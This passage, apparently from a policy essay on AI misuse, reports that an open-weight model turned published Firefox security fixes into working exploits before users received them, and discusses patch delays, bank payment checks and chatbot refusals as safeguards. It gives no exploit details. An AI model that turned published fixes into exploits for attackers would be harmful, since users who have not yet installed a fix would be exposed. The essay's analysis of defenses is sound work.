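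Recent evidence about software patching is better, and it is worrying. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits. The developers had published these fixes but not yet sent them to users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, and the exploits would have needed only one click from the victim.

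A published repair therefore also tells attackers where the flaw is, and users are in more danger until they install it. The calculation above counts users as safe if they install the repair before June, but an attacker might use an existing open model to exploit the flaw during the 30 days before they do. Software makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. They will have to do so while handling more flaws, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in reported vulnerabilities after the release of Claude Mythos.

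Banks can apply a similar check to fraud. A bank can see when a company is about to send a large sum to an account it has never paid before, and can hold the payment until somebody confirms it by phone. The bank can do this regardless of which model wrote the email requesting the payment.

All these checks work only when the harm depends on something that somebody controls, such as a DNA order, a software flaw or a bank transfer. Someone can make a sexual image of a classmate or write a threatening message without any of these. General refusals on popular chatbots can still prevent some of this abuse, because casual users may not bother to find an unrestricted model.
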